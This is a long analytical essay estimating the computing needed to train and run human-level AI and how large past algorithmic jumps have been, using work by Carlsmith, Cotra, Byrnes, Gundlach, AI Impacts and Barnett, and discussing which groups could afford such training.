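The method he relies on most adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each one passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. A computer might need anything from 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal. The low figures and the high figures give the two ends of his range:

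10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Another method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computing that software uses to estimate what the whole brain would need. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and because he also used the visual cortex, and nobody is sure what it does.

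His third method sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle in physics gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The real figure is probably far lower, because neurons use much of their energy to move signals, which isn't computation. He only briefly discusses the last method, which uses the amount of communication inside the brain.

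Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. He warned that his academic background is in philosophy, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumed that the computer has all the memory it can use and can read it fast enough, so although one data-centre GPU can run at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it might not be able to do a brain's work.

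### From a second to a lifetime

Carlsmith's figure is for running a mind that already exists. Cotra worked out what it would take to train one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several comparisons with biology to estimate the computing needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world economy. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which treats growing up as a training run. She allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

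10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post took a slightly lower figure, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and put its price at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. The sum is easy to check:

3 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 83,000 GPU-hours

At $200,000, each GPU-hour costs $2.40. A thousand GPUs would finish in about three and a half days.

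That schedule is optimistic because real training runs don't keep every GPU working at full speed, and developers may not be able to divide a lifetime of learning among a thousand chips. To get through 32 years of experience more than 3,000 times as fast as a person, many copies of the learner would have to study different things and then combine what they had learned. If each lesson depends on the one before, extra chips won't help much.

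Developers have been able to afford a human lifetime's worth of computing for years. GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and it was far less capable than a person. The lifetime anchor can therefore apply only to a method that learns much more efficiently than the one used to train GPT-3.

Cotra expected 10²⁴ FLOP to be too little, so she raised her median for the lifetime anchor a thousandfold, to about 10²⁷, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. She also cited a rough comparison in which human technology typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as its natural counterparts. She called the thousandfold increase "somewhat arbitrary" in effect,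 and gave it a very wide margin of error.

She then raised the median again, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could produce AI that transformed the economy, some rich company would already have done it. She gave the lifetime anchor a 5% chance of being the right comparison.

Her reasoning is sound for the question she asked, which was how much computing 2020's algorithms would need after a few years of improvement. It is much weaker when applied to an undiscovered algorithm. Companies can't buy a cheap training run for a method they don't have, so if an idea is missing, we would expect nobody to have done one. Her comparisons with existing AI systems have the same limitation. The comparison with other technologies is more relevant, because a first attempt at a brain-like learner would also be a human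 copy of something natural.

### Byrnes's one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AGI, but leaves his reasons to an older post. That post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), is mostly about running an AGI, not training one. In it he gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the time, can run an AGI at human speed and with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers have already had about three years to refine the method.

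Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of synapses and signals but prefers the low values. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, and that 1 FLOP per signal is enough, since some of what neurons do with incoming signals looks like simple logic. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10¹³.

He treats 10¹⁴ as a very cautious upper bound, because he expects a program that uses the brain's method to need perhaps a hundred times less computing than one that imitates its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer struggled to make a perfect software copy of it run on a 3-gigahertz computer. Ordinary copies, good enough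 to play the games, had run in the 1990s on 25-megahertz machines, whose clock speed was 120 times lower.

The example shows that a saving of this size is possible when programmers understand the original. Byrnes admits that he does not justify the factor of 100 for the brain. His argument about running an AGI hardly depends on that factor, because the card already comes close to his upper bound.

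Training on the same card does need it. A card that works as fast as a brain takes as long as a brain to live through a lifetime:

| Brain speed assumed | Total for 32 years | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (his upper bound) | 10²³ FLOP | 38 years |
| 10¹² (upper bound, with the hundredfold saving) | 10²¹ FLOP | 4.6 months |
| 10¹¹ (low end of his count, with the saving) | 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 weeks |

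Byrnes also expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, assuming that developers spread the work over many chips. At his upper bound, they would need about 1,000 gaming cards to finish in two weeks. One data-centre GPU would perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, which is a fair reading of what he has in mind. Elsewhere he guesses that the new method will need a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train LLMs in 2022, when the largest runs took 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

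Estimates differ widely on how much more computing it takes to train a mind than to run it for a year. Byrnes points out that raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. For a mind that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a ratio of 20 means training takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $42,000 at $2.40 a GPU-hour. A ratio of 300 million means training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP, which would cost more than $600 billion.

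Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for the difference. Some people say a brain is so large that it would ideally learn for millions of years, but that animals never evolved to learn for that long because they die of other things first. He thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. If it does, a brain-like learner trained for one lifetime would still be human-level, but people with large computers could improve it enormously by training it for longer.

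An AGI might also need less computing than a brain does. Christiano noted in 2018 that a program can beat any human at chess with less computing than an insect's brain performs, and he thought it conceivable that a mind as clever as a crow, but designed for science, would outdo human scientists. Byrnes estimates that such a chess program has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Chess is narrow and has fixed rules, so it is weak evidence about science. But brains did not evolve to do research, and nobody knows how much computing a design built for research would save.

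### What would raise the bill

Evolution may have done part of the training before birth. If a baby starts with knowledge that took hundreds of millions of years to acquire, a lifetime leaves out most of the cost. Cotra estimated the whole of it by supposing that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

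Nobody could pay for as much computation as evolution used, but a learner would almost certainly need far less, because natural selection is a wasteful way to search. By Cotra's figures, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet it produced a system that plays a complicated strategy game. What evolution passes on must also fit in the genome's 750 megabytes, and Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the useful part by trial and error. If he is right, evolution's contribution adds to the cost of finding the method but hardly changes the cost of the final run. Cotra's thousandfold increase includes the effect of inborn knowledge, and would raise the reader's $200,000 to $200 million.

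Early versions would also waste computing. Byrnes's main doubt about his own estimate is that researchers might miss a principle of the brain that saves a great deal of computing but isn't strictly necessary, and use more chips instead. He thinks this could make his estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. His 75% also applies only after three years of refinement. If the method's efficiency improved tenfold a year, those three years would eliminate the 1,000-fold waste that Greenblatt imagined in an early version. Byrnes's refined system and Greenblatt's early one could therefore be the same method at different stages of development.

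Byrnes replies that people run far more experiments on small computers than on the largest ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the method and get it to human level on the computers it already has. That is plausible if the first version needs hundreds of chips. If it needed a hundred thousand, the group would have to find a rich partner and would be much easier to notice.

Failed experiments multiply the cost for the first group to discover the idea. If a group needs 100 full-length attempts at 3 × 10²³ FLOP each, the total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $20 million and keep 1,000 GPUs busy for almost a year. The real number of attempts could be much higher or lower, and most failures should show up in small, cheap tests. Anyone who copies a published method avoids nearly all of this expense, so failed experiments limit how many groups could discover the idea much more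 than how many could use it.

Finally, ordinary chips may be poorly suited to computing the way the brain does. A brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing, while a GPU keeps its data in separate memory and can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them. In the discussion under Byrnes's 2023 post, Cannell argued that a brain-sized network would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, while the RTX 4090 can read 10¹². On those figures, running one such network would take about 100 cards, and he has estimated that training would take around 1,000. If a whole lifetime of learning needed a hundred times as many cards, the reader's $200,000 would become $20 million.

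Byrnes replied that a mind contains much less information than its synapse count suggests. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and knows about 100 times as much as any person, and that about a tenth of the cortex stores that kind of knowledge:

100 gigabytes ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 gigabytes

The card could read all of that 100 times a second. Another reader objected that this assumes an LLM already stores what human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books or more. He said this didn't change his conclusion, but an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would need several cards.

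A second correction matters more for training. Byrnes came to accept that a learner needs far more storage than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to identify the right ones. He expects a program to need this extra storage less than 1% of the time. If he is wrong, Cannell's objection is strongest during training, where the case for a single card is already weakest. Developers can reduce the problem by running many copies of a learner that share the same stored knowledge, so that the chip fetches each number once and uses it for all of them, as AI companies already do with LLMs.

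### How many groups could pay

Byrnes predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that "tens of thousands" of groups will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known, but he doesn't show how he arrived at the number. To check it, the next table prices each total at $2.40 a GPU-hour. The last column is a rough guess at how many groups could rent the chips, based on the price and the number of chips, since there is no census of such groups.

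| Training total | GPU-hours | Rent | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (one GPU for two weeks) | 340 | $800 | Millions of people |
| 3 × 10²³ (the reader's lifetime) | 83,000 | $200,000 | Tens of thousands of organisations, probably more |
| 10²⁴ (Cotra's lifetime sum) | 280,000 | $670,000 | Tens of thousands |
| 3 × 10²⁵ (100 attempts, or a hundredfold penalty) | 8.3 million | $20 million | Perhaps a few thousand |
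| 10²⁷ (Cotra's first median) | 280 million | $670 million | A few dozen |
| 10²⁸ (her median after the market argument) | 2.8 billion | $6.7 billion | Perhaps ten |

Byrnes's estimate of how many teams could turn a published algorithm into a working system is too low for his own hardware estimate. Gamers and others had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, and anyone with a credit card can rent something similar. If training costs $800, skill is the only real limit, and tens of thousands of teams might be a fair guess.

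But Byrnes could be wrong about one card by a factor of several hundred, and there would still be too many capable groups for a government to watch one by one. The world has more than 20,000 universities, and many more companies that could find $200,000 for a project they believed in. A group wouldn't need to rent 1,000 GPUs at once, since 100 would finish the same work in five weeks. Even then, the training runs would fall well below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin.

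If the total is another thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, a company would need more than 100,000 GPUs for about four months, and only the kind of organisation that Alexander expects to get there first could do it. The important disagreement is therefore about how much computing the first working version would waste, more than about whether a gaming card could eventually be enough. The lifetime anchor is a reason to take the low estimates seriously, but the evidence from existing technology suggests that first attempts would be nearer the high end.

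High training costs would also protect against only some of the dangers. Byrnes expects that someone would eventually leak the finished system, and that modifying a leaked AGI would be about as risky as training one but take far less computing. A company might spend billions training the first AGI, but if it runs on one gaming card, anyone with such a card and a copy of the file could use it.

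## How large a jump single ideas have produced

A small group with cheap hardware would surprise the world only if its idea also made AI far more capable in one step. Byrnes expects such a step, while Greenblatt expects a series of smaller ones. Some researchers have estimated how much the main ideas behind LLMs contributed, and others have searched the history of technology for sudden jumps.

### Taking the Transformer apart

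The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied hundreds of models trained since 2012 and concluded that the computing needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction by 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which ideas had produced that gain. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the differences were small. The largest came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range, which cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of marking each word's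 position cut it by a factor of 1.44, and different schedules for slowing learning down changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the savings measured separately for four refinements made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold saving, but a Transformer with all four needed only 1.33 times less computing than one with none. Gundlach's team compares swapping one refinement at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its parts don't suit each other, so this method exaggerates what each part contributed.

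The gain from the LSTM to the Transformer was much larger, and it grew with scale. In the revised version of the study, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated from this to a 77-fold advantage at 2017 computing levels and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels.

The only other idea that came close to mattering as much corrected a mistake. In 2020 researchers published advice on how to divide computing between a larger model and more training text, and it favoured larger models too strongly. A 2022 study, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, found that the two should grow equally. Gundlach's team credits the correction with a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Everything else they counted comes to about 2.6-fold:

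352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a scale where every doubling counts equally, the Transformer and the correction account for 88% of the total. This suggests that a decade of apparently steady progress came mostly from these two ideas, and that one contributed far more than the other.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the LSTM measurements stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP. The study extrapolates them about 100,000-fold, to the roughly 10²² FLOP it takes as typical of notable models in 2023, though the largest runs that year used more. Over that range, the Transformer's advantage grows 19-fold if it increases 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in computing, and 52-fold if it increases 2.2-fold. The first version of the study, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the revised figure.

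The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on scaling up LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap. The 2.6-fold figure, however, may be too low. It includes a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, but Forethought cites two other studies that put this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs.

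### Why estimates of progress disagree

Gundlach's result changes what the eight-month halving time means. Suppose the Transformer was 50 times as efficient as the LSTM at the size of 2018's training runs, and 500 times as efficient at the size of 2025's. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms would appear to have improved tenfold in those seven years even if nobody had a new idea. Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, to explain why he thinks the halving time is misleading.

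Ho's team could not reliably separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of bigger runs, even with data on models of many sizes, because later models also tended to be larger. Gundlach's team mentions an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimated progress about tenfold.

Forethought cites gains from 2017 to 2025 of 21,400-fold overall and 155-fold with computing held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, both from the first version of Gundlach's study. Forethought converts these into doubling times of about seven and 13 months. The fixed-computing figure matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. The Transformer accounts for most of even the smaller gain. On the study's trend, its advantage at 10¹⁸ FLOP would be roughly 60-fold, which leaves a factor of between two and three for eight years of other work.

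*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a far higher rate. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. The post's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

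A critic objected that the results were too unstable to trust. The rate was about 30,000-fold a year for models that reached a score of 45 and about twofold for those that reached 50. Newer models may also have trained on material similar to the tests, and reasoning models do more of their computing after training, which this method doesn't count. The critic still agreed that threefold a year, the rate usually drawn from Ho's study, was too low for this kind of progress.

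Unlike the rate from Ho's team, MIRI's includes later training stages, better data and training a small model on a large model's answers. That last method makes the small model cheap, but only after someone has paid for the large one. MIRI's figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly others could follow a breakthrough than to how large a jump the breakthrough would produce. At 20-fold a year, a training run that needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need 10²⁴ after about 2.3 years, and its price would fall from about $670 million to about $670,000. A new paradigm might not follow that rate, but even a much slower rate would eventually make an expensive first system affordable for thousands of groups.

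### Byrnes's reading: one big idea and little beyond it

Byrnes thinks the Transformer made a huge difference, and that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably produced less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He first guessed three- to fivefold, then raised the figure after readers mentioned tricks he had left out. He says he has no experience training LLMs.

He puts the rest of the progress into four other categories. Engineers have made it practical for models to read much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. They have also adapted training to each new generation of chips. This takes constant effort, and the gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Companies have bought or generated better training data. Methods such as training models to reason have given them new abilities that a measure of efficiency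 doesn't capture well.

Byrnes doubts a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains were running at about fourfold a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, although Amodei did not claim that it had always been so high. Byrnes suspects that the estimate counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and they are busy only 40% of the time because they wait for each other, compared with 60% in its old cluster. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who assumed that the new chips would be as busy as the old ones has already counted that gain as part of the added computing power.

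He checked his account against nanochat, a small LLM that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat about $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes splits it as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (adapting to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He says it "might be something like" this. The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's price data, but the other factors are guesses he chose to fit the total. The sum shows his account is possible, but many other combinations would fit equally well.

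| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Computing needed for a given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version | The same, with computing held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2017–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Byrnes | The learning algorithm alone, after the Transformer | 2018–2026 | At most about 1.3-fold |
| MIRI | Computing needed for a given benchmark score, with all training stages | 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

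These numbers matter to Byrnes because of the dispute over how fast AI would take off. One view, which he associates with Christiano, is that once people try to do something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could plausibly come close to that year's best results within three years. The opposing view is that it takes thousands of person-years of small discoveries to turn a first version into a good one. Byrnes thinks LLMs fit Christiano's view better. If the next paradigm does too, little work would remain after the central idea, and progress from then on would be fast. Christiano's claim about graduate students therefore supports the case against the gradual takeoff he expects.

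Byrnes's tenfold figure is weak because it leaves out long texts, better data and training in reasoning, which took thousands of people years of work and without which today's LLMs would be much less useful. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would depend far less on data and computing, but Greenblatt disputes the premises of that reply, so the history of LLMs can't settle the argument. Byrnes concedes that adapting a careless first version to its hardware could make it 20 times as efficient, and says that this kind of comparison isn't strong evidence for either side.

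### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI has had few ideas on the scale of the Transformer, so a larger sample has to come from outside the field. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for jumps in the history of technology.

They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800, then 100 years of progress has arrived in five years, which is 95 years early. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

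AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It investigated 38 trends in 21 areas. Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend, and Grace (2020) counted five more that clearly brought forward between ten and a hundred years of progress. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. This share is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps.

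These results are hard to turn into a probability for AI. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would mean about a 2% chance of one over twenty years. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI set five new records a year, each with a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be 76%. The 2% figure comes from an average that includes centuries in which almost nothing happened, and the 76% figure treats every small improvement as a fresh chance of a large jump. The study gives no reason to prefer either for AI.

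Some of the largest jumps came more from ambition than from a new idea. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years of progress in the height of the tallest structure, and the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, was a jump of about 400 years in ship size. A company that used all its computer chips for one training run would produce a jump of this kind.

Other jumps came from a new principle. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sped up short messages by more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. It failed within weeks, and a lasting cable followed only in 1866. In superconductors, which carry current without resistance, a new compound in 1986 raised the highest working temperature by 26 years of progress, and another in 1987 raised it by 140 years. The weaker compound came first, as Christiano would expect, but only by about a year.

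AI Impacts examined two AI cases, a chess rating list from 1984 to 2018 and the image-recognition program AlexNet, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. AlexNet's results in 2012 persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare them with.

The Transformer would probably not have counted either. Computing for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and on Ho's estimate efficiency improved about 2.8-fold, so effective compute grew about 11.6-fold a year. A 77-fold gain is then worth

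log 77 ÷ log 11.6 ≈ 1.8 years

Ho's rate already includes the Transformer's contribution, so comparing the Transformer with that rate makes the jump look smaller than it was. Even if algorithms had not otherwise improved, the Transformer would have been worth only about three years of growth in computing. When a field moves this fast, an idea has to be extraordinarily good to bring forward ten years of progress.

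### The nuclear chain reaction

People who expect a sudden jump most often cite nuclear weapons, and Christiano accepts them as the biggest exception to his view. AI Impacts estimates that they brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight in TNT. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak.

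The jump was so large because the energy came from a different source. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the outer parts of atoms, and no improvement to them could approach the energy released by splitting a nucleus. People who believe general AI needs a missing idea see LLMs in a similar way, as chemical explosives that keep improving.

The size of the jump from chemical to nuclear explosives was easier to predict than its date. By the early 1900s physicists had measured the heat radium gives off and knew that atoms held vastly more energy than any chemical reaction releases. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, when nobody knew how to release that energy. The human brain gives a similar hint about how capable AGI could be, but a weaker one about superintelligence, because nobody has measured a mind far beyond a person's.

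The weapon also took years to build. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere learned of it within weeks. Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, twelve years after Szilard's idea. The American project employed more than 100,000 people and spent about nine-tenths of its money on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium.

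The main difference between the bomb and the AI that Byrnes expects is that the bomb needed factories. After the pile worked, people still needed years to make enough material, however well they understood the physics. A learning algorithm that runs on a few rented chips would not need this production stage. If the first version needed 100,000 chips, its developers would have to find them, although a large company may already own that many. The chain reaction therefore supports the claim that one idea can make a technology thousands of times more powerful, but it is poor evidence that this can happen within weeks of the first success.

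### How long ideas took to have an effect

Developers spent part of the five years between the Transformer's publication and ChatGPT scaling it up. By Gundlach's extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023, with no change to the basic idea.

The mistake about how to divide computing between model size and data lasted two years. Byrnes thinks this was probably because the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs with different settings. The flaw was nearly invisible in small tests, and companies corrected it fairly quickly once scaling up made it expensive.

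The lag was shorter for reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length. Forethought thinks this training probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance in recent years. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times as much computing in the text-prediction stage, though reasoning models cost more to run. That gain equals about one year of progress at the pace described above.

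The date of the idea behind reasoning models depends on what one counts, because reinforcement learning is decades old. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two and a half years later, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method four months after that, in January 2025. In July 2025, ten months after OpenAI's release, experimental reasoning systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

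The second lag was shorter mainly because companies already had large trained models, the chips to run them and millions of customers. They could add the new training stage to what they had. A new idea that improves LLMs would have the same advantages. Companies pursuing an idea that replaces LLMs could use the same chips and hire the same engineers, but they could not build on the trained models.

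### An idea unlike any before it

A compute-equivalent gain can't measure an idea that AGI depends on, because no amount of compute would get the old method to the same result. The Transformer's results are a small hint of this. Its advantage was 7.9-fold on the easy target and 29-fold on the harder one, so the measured size of an idea depends on how hard the target is. Past gains therefore can't set an upper limit on the next one.

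In small tests the Transformer, the best idea in the field's recent history, looked several times better than its rival, a noticeable but hardly alarming improvement. This suggests that outsiders should expect the first evidence of a new paradigm to be modest, even if its eventual effect is enormous.

The cases suggest that a large effect follows a convincing first result by several months to several years. Byrnes's range of zero to two years overlaps with this, but none of the cases is a precedent for its low end, in which a system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week. Reasoning models are probably the best guide if the new method runs on existing chips, and their abilities still took many months to develop after the first release.

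In all of these cases, people had to do the remaining work, because inventions such as the telegraph and the bomb could not improve themselves. An AI that could do research might take over part of its own development as soon as it worked, so the lag would probably be shorter than in the historical cases.

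## Where breakthroughs come from and how long they stay secret

How quickly a new idea has a large effect depends partly on who has it and when other people find out. If new ideas come only from companies with giant data centres, governments have only a few places to watch. If anyone with a few chips can come up with one, there are far too many places to watch, and outsiders will find out only if the finder publishes the idea or someone leaks it.

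### The hardware behind past ideas

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing researchers used to develop past ideas. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the text-prediction stage of training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He went back to the paper that introduced each innovation, added up the FLOP used to train every model its authors had trained, and noted the combined speed of their chips where he could.

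The table gives four of his totals, converted into running time and rental cost on one data-centre GPU at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and $2.40 an hour.

| Innovation | Computing in the original paper | Time on one GPU at full speed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 11 hours | $27 |
| FlashAttention (2022), a faster way to do the Transformer's main calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 week | $415 |
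| Chinchilla (2022), the correction to how developers divide computing | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 years | $70,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024), the largest total on the list | 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 years | $257,000 |

Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real bills might be two or three times higher. Even then, none of the 36 ideas took a million dollars' worth of today's computing. An idea's cost is also a poor guide to its value. The Transformer brought a far larger gain than Chinchilla's correction and took about 1/2,600 of the computing.

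Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the answers were right. Some still needed many chips at once for short tests.

Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed half of the 36 if a legal cap had held each project to the computing used to train GPT-2. A cap of eight H100s, a common data-centre GPU, would also have allowed about half. He thinks these figures exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers under a strict limit would have run smaller tests or kept their chips busy for longer. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

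However, developing new ideas is taking more computing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the computing used rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Only a well-funded group could afford that, though it is still 10 to 100 times less computing than developers used for the largest models of 2025.

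All of these totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the idea built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They also exclude the closed companies and the later stages of training. A project with a published total of $27 in computing might have cost many times more. But a university department could still afford a cheap idea at a thousand times its published total.

Companies produced 29 of the 36 ideas on the list, and universities produced the other seven, including FlashAttention. This is weak evidence that a new paradigm would come from a company, because a list of improvements to LLMs favours people paid to improve LLMs. A replacement for the LLM might come from somewhere else, as Byrnes expects.

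Josephson looks at similar history and concludes instead that the largest advances needed a great deal of computing to develop and validate, and that they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. The Transformer dominates his estimate, yet its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight GPUs. Both accounts can be right if finding an idea takes little computing and showing how good it is takes much more. A small group could then find an important idea without knowing how good it was.

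### Laboratories that are looking elsewhere

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which sells no product. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AlexNet had needed two GPUs and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated to about two of today's.

Sutskever thinks the bottleneck has moved from computing power to ideas. In the 1990s people had good ideas but only enough computing power for tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Computers are now large enough to test most ideas, but the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas. He expects current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", because models generalise much less reliably than people do.

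Patel objected that the Transformer didn't become famous straight away. People built on it because it kept working at larger scales, so a laboratory with fifty ideas and fewer chips might not be able to tell which was the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but replied that a company doing something different doesn't need the largest scale to prove its idea works, and that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else. He runs SSI and has to raise money for it, so this is partly a sales pitch.

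SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Sutskever gave no chip count, but if the company spent half the money renting GPUs at $2.40 an hour each, it could run about 36,000 of them for two years. At full speed, they would take about eight hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Barnett's trend gives for a typical innovation in 2028. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large companies divide their computing among many products and research projects.

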